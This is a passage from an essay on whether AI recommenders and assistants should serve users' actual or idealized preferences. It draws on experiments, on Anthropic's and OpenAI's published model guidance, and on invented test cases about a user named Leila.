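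The system that predicted ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one that predicted actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. More people chose the article recommended by the actual-preference system, 52 per cent against 40 per cent, and people enjoyed reading it more, 4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale. Those who received the ideal recommendation felt better off after reading, 3.91 against 3.20, and thought their time better spent, 4.26 against 3.87. They were also willing to pay slightly more for the service, $2.19 a month against $1.84.

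The experiment measured people's feelings a few minutes after they read a single article, and nobody checked whether their finances improved. The models were also rough. In the training data, the top prediction was among a person's three favourites of the ten at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random pick. Still, the experiment shows that what people say they would ideally want differs enough from what they click on to change how they judge the result.

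It's harder to say which form the question has. "Ideally" could lead a reader to imagine what she would read if she were a better person, such as one who gets through long reports on trade policy after a day's work. This is the example form. The word could also lead her to consider what would be good for her to read as she is, which is the advice form. Khambatta and colleagues describe the ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which fits either reading.

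But the actual user answers the question, and she hasn't read the article. This avoids the worst effect of full information, since an omniscient reader would already know the news and wouldn't want to read any of it. However she interprets the question, it is therefore relative to her evidence.

The plan's demands on willpower are easier to overlook. Everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, including people who would have declined it. The benefits didn't depend significantly on whether they had chosen to read it, but outside an experiment people who decline an article don't read it. If an unread article does nobody any good, the ideal recommendation has to be worth at least 1.3 times as much to a reader as its rival (52/40) to do as much good overall. An advisor who took people's habits as given would account for this. The example form would not, because the reader's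 better self would read every recommended article.

People often can't explain why they prefer one thing to another, which also limits what a system can learn by asking them about their ideals. For this reason, *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against replacing evidence from behaviour with stated preferences, and recommends using both, along with signs of people's psychological states.

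### What a user would endorse on reflection

AI companies also publish documents that describe how they want their models to treat users. Of these, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) most plainly appeals to an improved version of the user. Joe Carlsmith, one of its lead authors, has doubted that any hypothetical self has privileged authority over the actual one.

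In the guidance for its Claude models that was online in June 2026, Anthropic accepts a person's reliance on Claude if it is the kind she "would endorse on reflection". Someone who needs some code, for example, may not want to learn to write it herself, and Claude can supply it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

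This wording has the form of advice, because the reflective person judges the reliance of her actual self. The example form would give poor results here, since an ideal user who already programmed perfectly would need neither the code nor the lessons. Reflection is also a much smaller idealization than omniscience. It gives the user time to think but no new facts or skills, so the standard stays fairly close to her own evidence.

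Even so, a careless reader could apply it wrongly. Suppose Noor talks to Claude during panic attacks. When she is calm enough to reflect, she doesn't need these conversations and may find them embarrassing. Calm Noor would not rely on Claude, but she may well want the panicking Noor to have someone to talk to. Anthropic's own example about emotional support fits the question of what she would want for her panicking self. Claude can give the support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it.

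Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, but not to assume too much about what they "really" want. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, though Anthropic also considers needless questions a fault. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it that way.

OpenAI puts more weight on the user's own choice. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company explains that models should help users "make their own best decisions" by trying to understand their goals, clarifying their assumptions and giving critical feedback. A model that did this would better inform the actual user and leave the decision to her. To choose which facts to mention, it would still need some idea of what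 she would care about if she knew them.

These documents state the companies' aims. Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of those aims, so the wording alone can't show which version of the user a model serves in practice.

### Agreeing with people's decisions or with their reasons

One way to test a user model is to check whether its advice matches what the person would decide. This can mislead, because two advisors may recommend the same thing for different reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement on advice from agreement on reasons in an experiment with 121 people from the United States and Britain.

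Participants completed a questionnaire measuring their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each involving a conflict between two values, and saw replies from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who scores higher on caring for others than on achievement, the party counts as the choice her values favour. One advisor recommended the party because being there shows she cares. Another recommended it because going would strengthen her reputation. The third argued that she should stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overstretching herself.

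When people chose which advisor to ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40 per cent of the time. The advisor that agreed with both their decision and their reasons got 31 per cent of the choices, and the one that agreed only with their decision got 29 per cent.

People may like advice that makes them think again without asking them to adopt someone else's values. A less interesting explanation is that the advisor that supposedly disagreed with a person may have recommended what she wanted to do. Her "decision" was the option favoured by her questionnaire scores, and Park and colleagues didn't assume that she would choose it herself. Someone who values her friends above her career may still need to prepare for tomorrow's presentation.

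The preference faded when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. Among those willing to use one, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both, and no advisor was a clear favourite. Participants declined to use any advisor in 12 per cent of cases when it would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see how the advisors would handle them, so some of this reluctance may have been ordinary caution.

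All three advisors addressed the actual user about her own situation, so their replies had the form of advice. None of them idealized her, and the study doesn't test for the conditional fallacy. It does suggest that a test could go wrong by checking only whether a system matches people's decisions. The example model and the advice model agree in many cases, such as giving Railton's dehydrated traveller clear liquids, so a system that matched them in those cases might be following either model. Its reasons would be better evidence of which one it follows, provided they actually produced the recommendation.

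### A check for the flaw

A more direct test would put all three forms of the question to the same user model. The following cases are invented. Leila's heating has failed, and the pump and the thermostat are equally likely to be the broken part. Each part costs £100, she can't return one she doesn't need, and an engineer would identify the fault for £30. She is also preparing for an exam and could either study at home for free, which she has twice given up within a fortnight, or pay for a weekly class. Finally, she can buy a season ticket for the opera or the cinema, or a single cheap opera ticket. Opera bores her now, and she doesn't know whether she would come to like it. In fact she never would, although she would love it if she had a trained ear.

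| | What would an ideal Leila do herself? | What would she want the actual Leila to do? | What would she want, using only Leila's evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken heating | Buy the faulty part | Buy the faulty part | Pay the engineer |
| Exam | Study at home | Join the class | Join the class |
| Season ticket | Opera | Cinema | One cheap opera ticket |

A system that sent Leila home to study and booked her ten operas would be serving the ideal Leila of the example model. One that got those two cases right but never recommended the engineer would be following the advice model with too much information. One that gave the same answers in every column probably wouldn't be distinguishing between the questions.

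Changing the engineer's fee gives a stronger test of the heating case. Buying a part at random would cost Leila £150 on average, so it is worth paying the engineer up to £50. If the fee rises from £30 to £60, the answer in the last column should therefore change, while the other two should stay the same. The tester shouldn't tell the system which part is broken, because the system could then tell Leila.

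The last column isn't always the best guide. If Leila had never tried to study at home but was sure she could, her own evidence might favour staying home, while an advisor who knew her better would still recommend the class.

None of the experiments by Liang, Khambatta, Park and their colleagues made this comparison. Researchers could make it with real people for the exam and the tickets by asking them beforehand what they wanted and checking later what they had done and how they felt about it. For the heating, researchers would have to judge the advice by its average cost over many households, because any household that guessed the right part would have been better off without the engineer.
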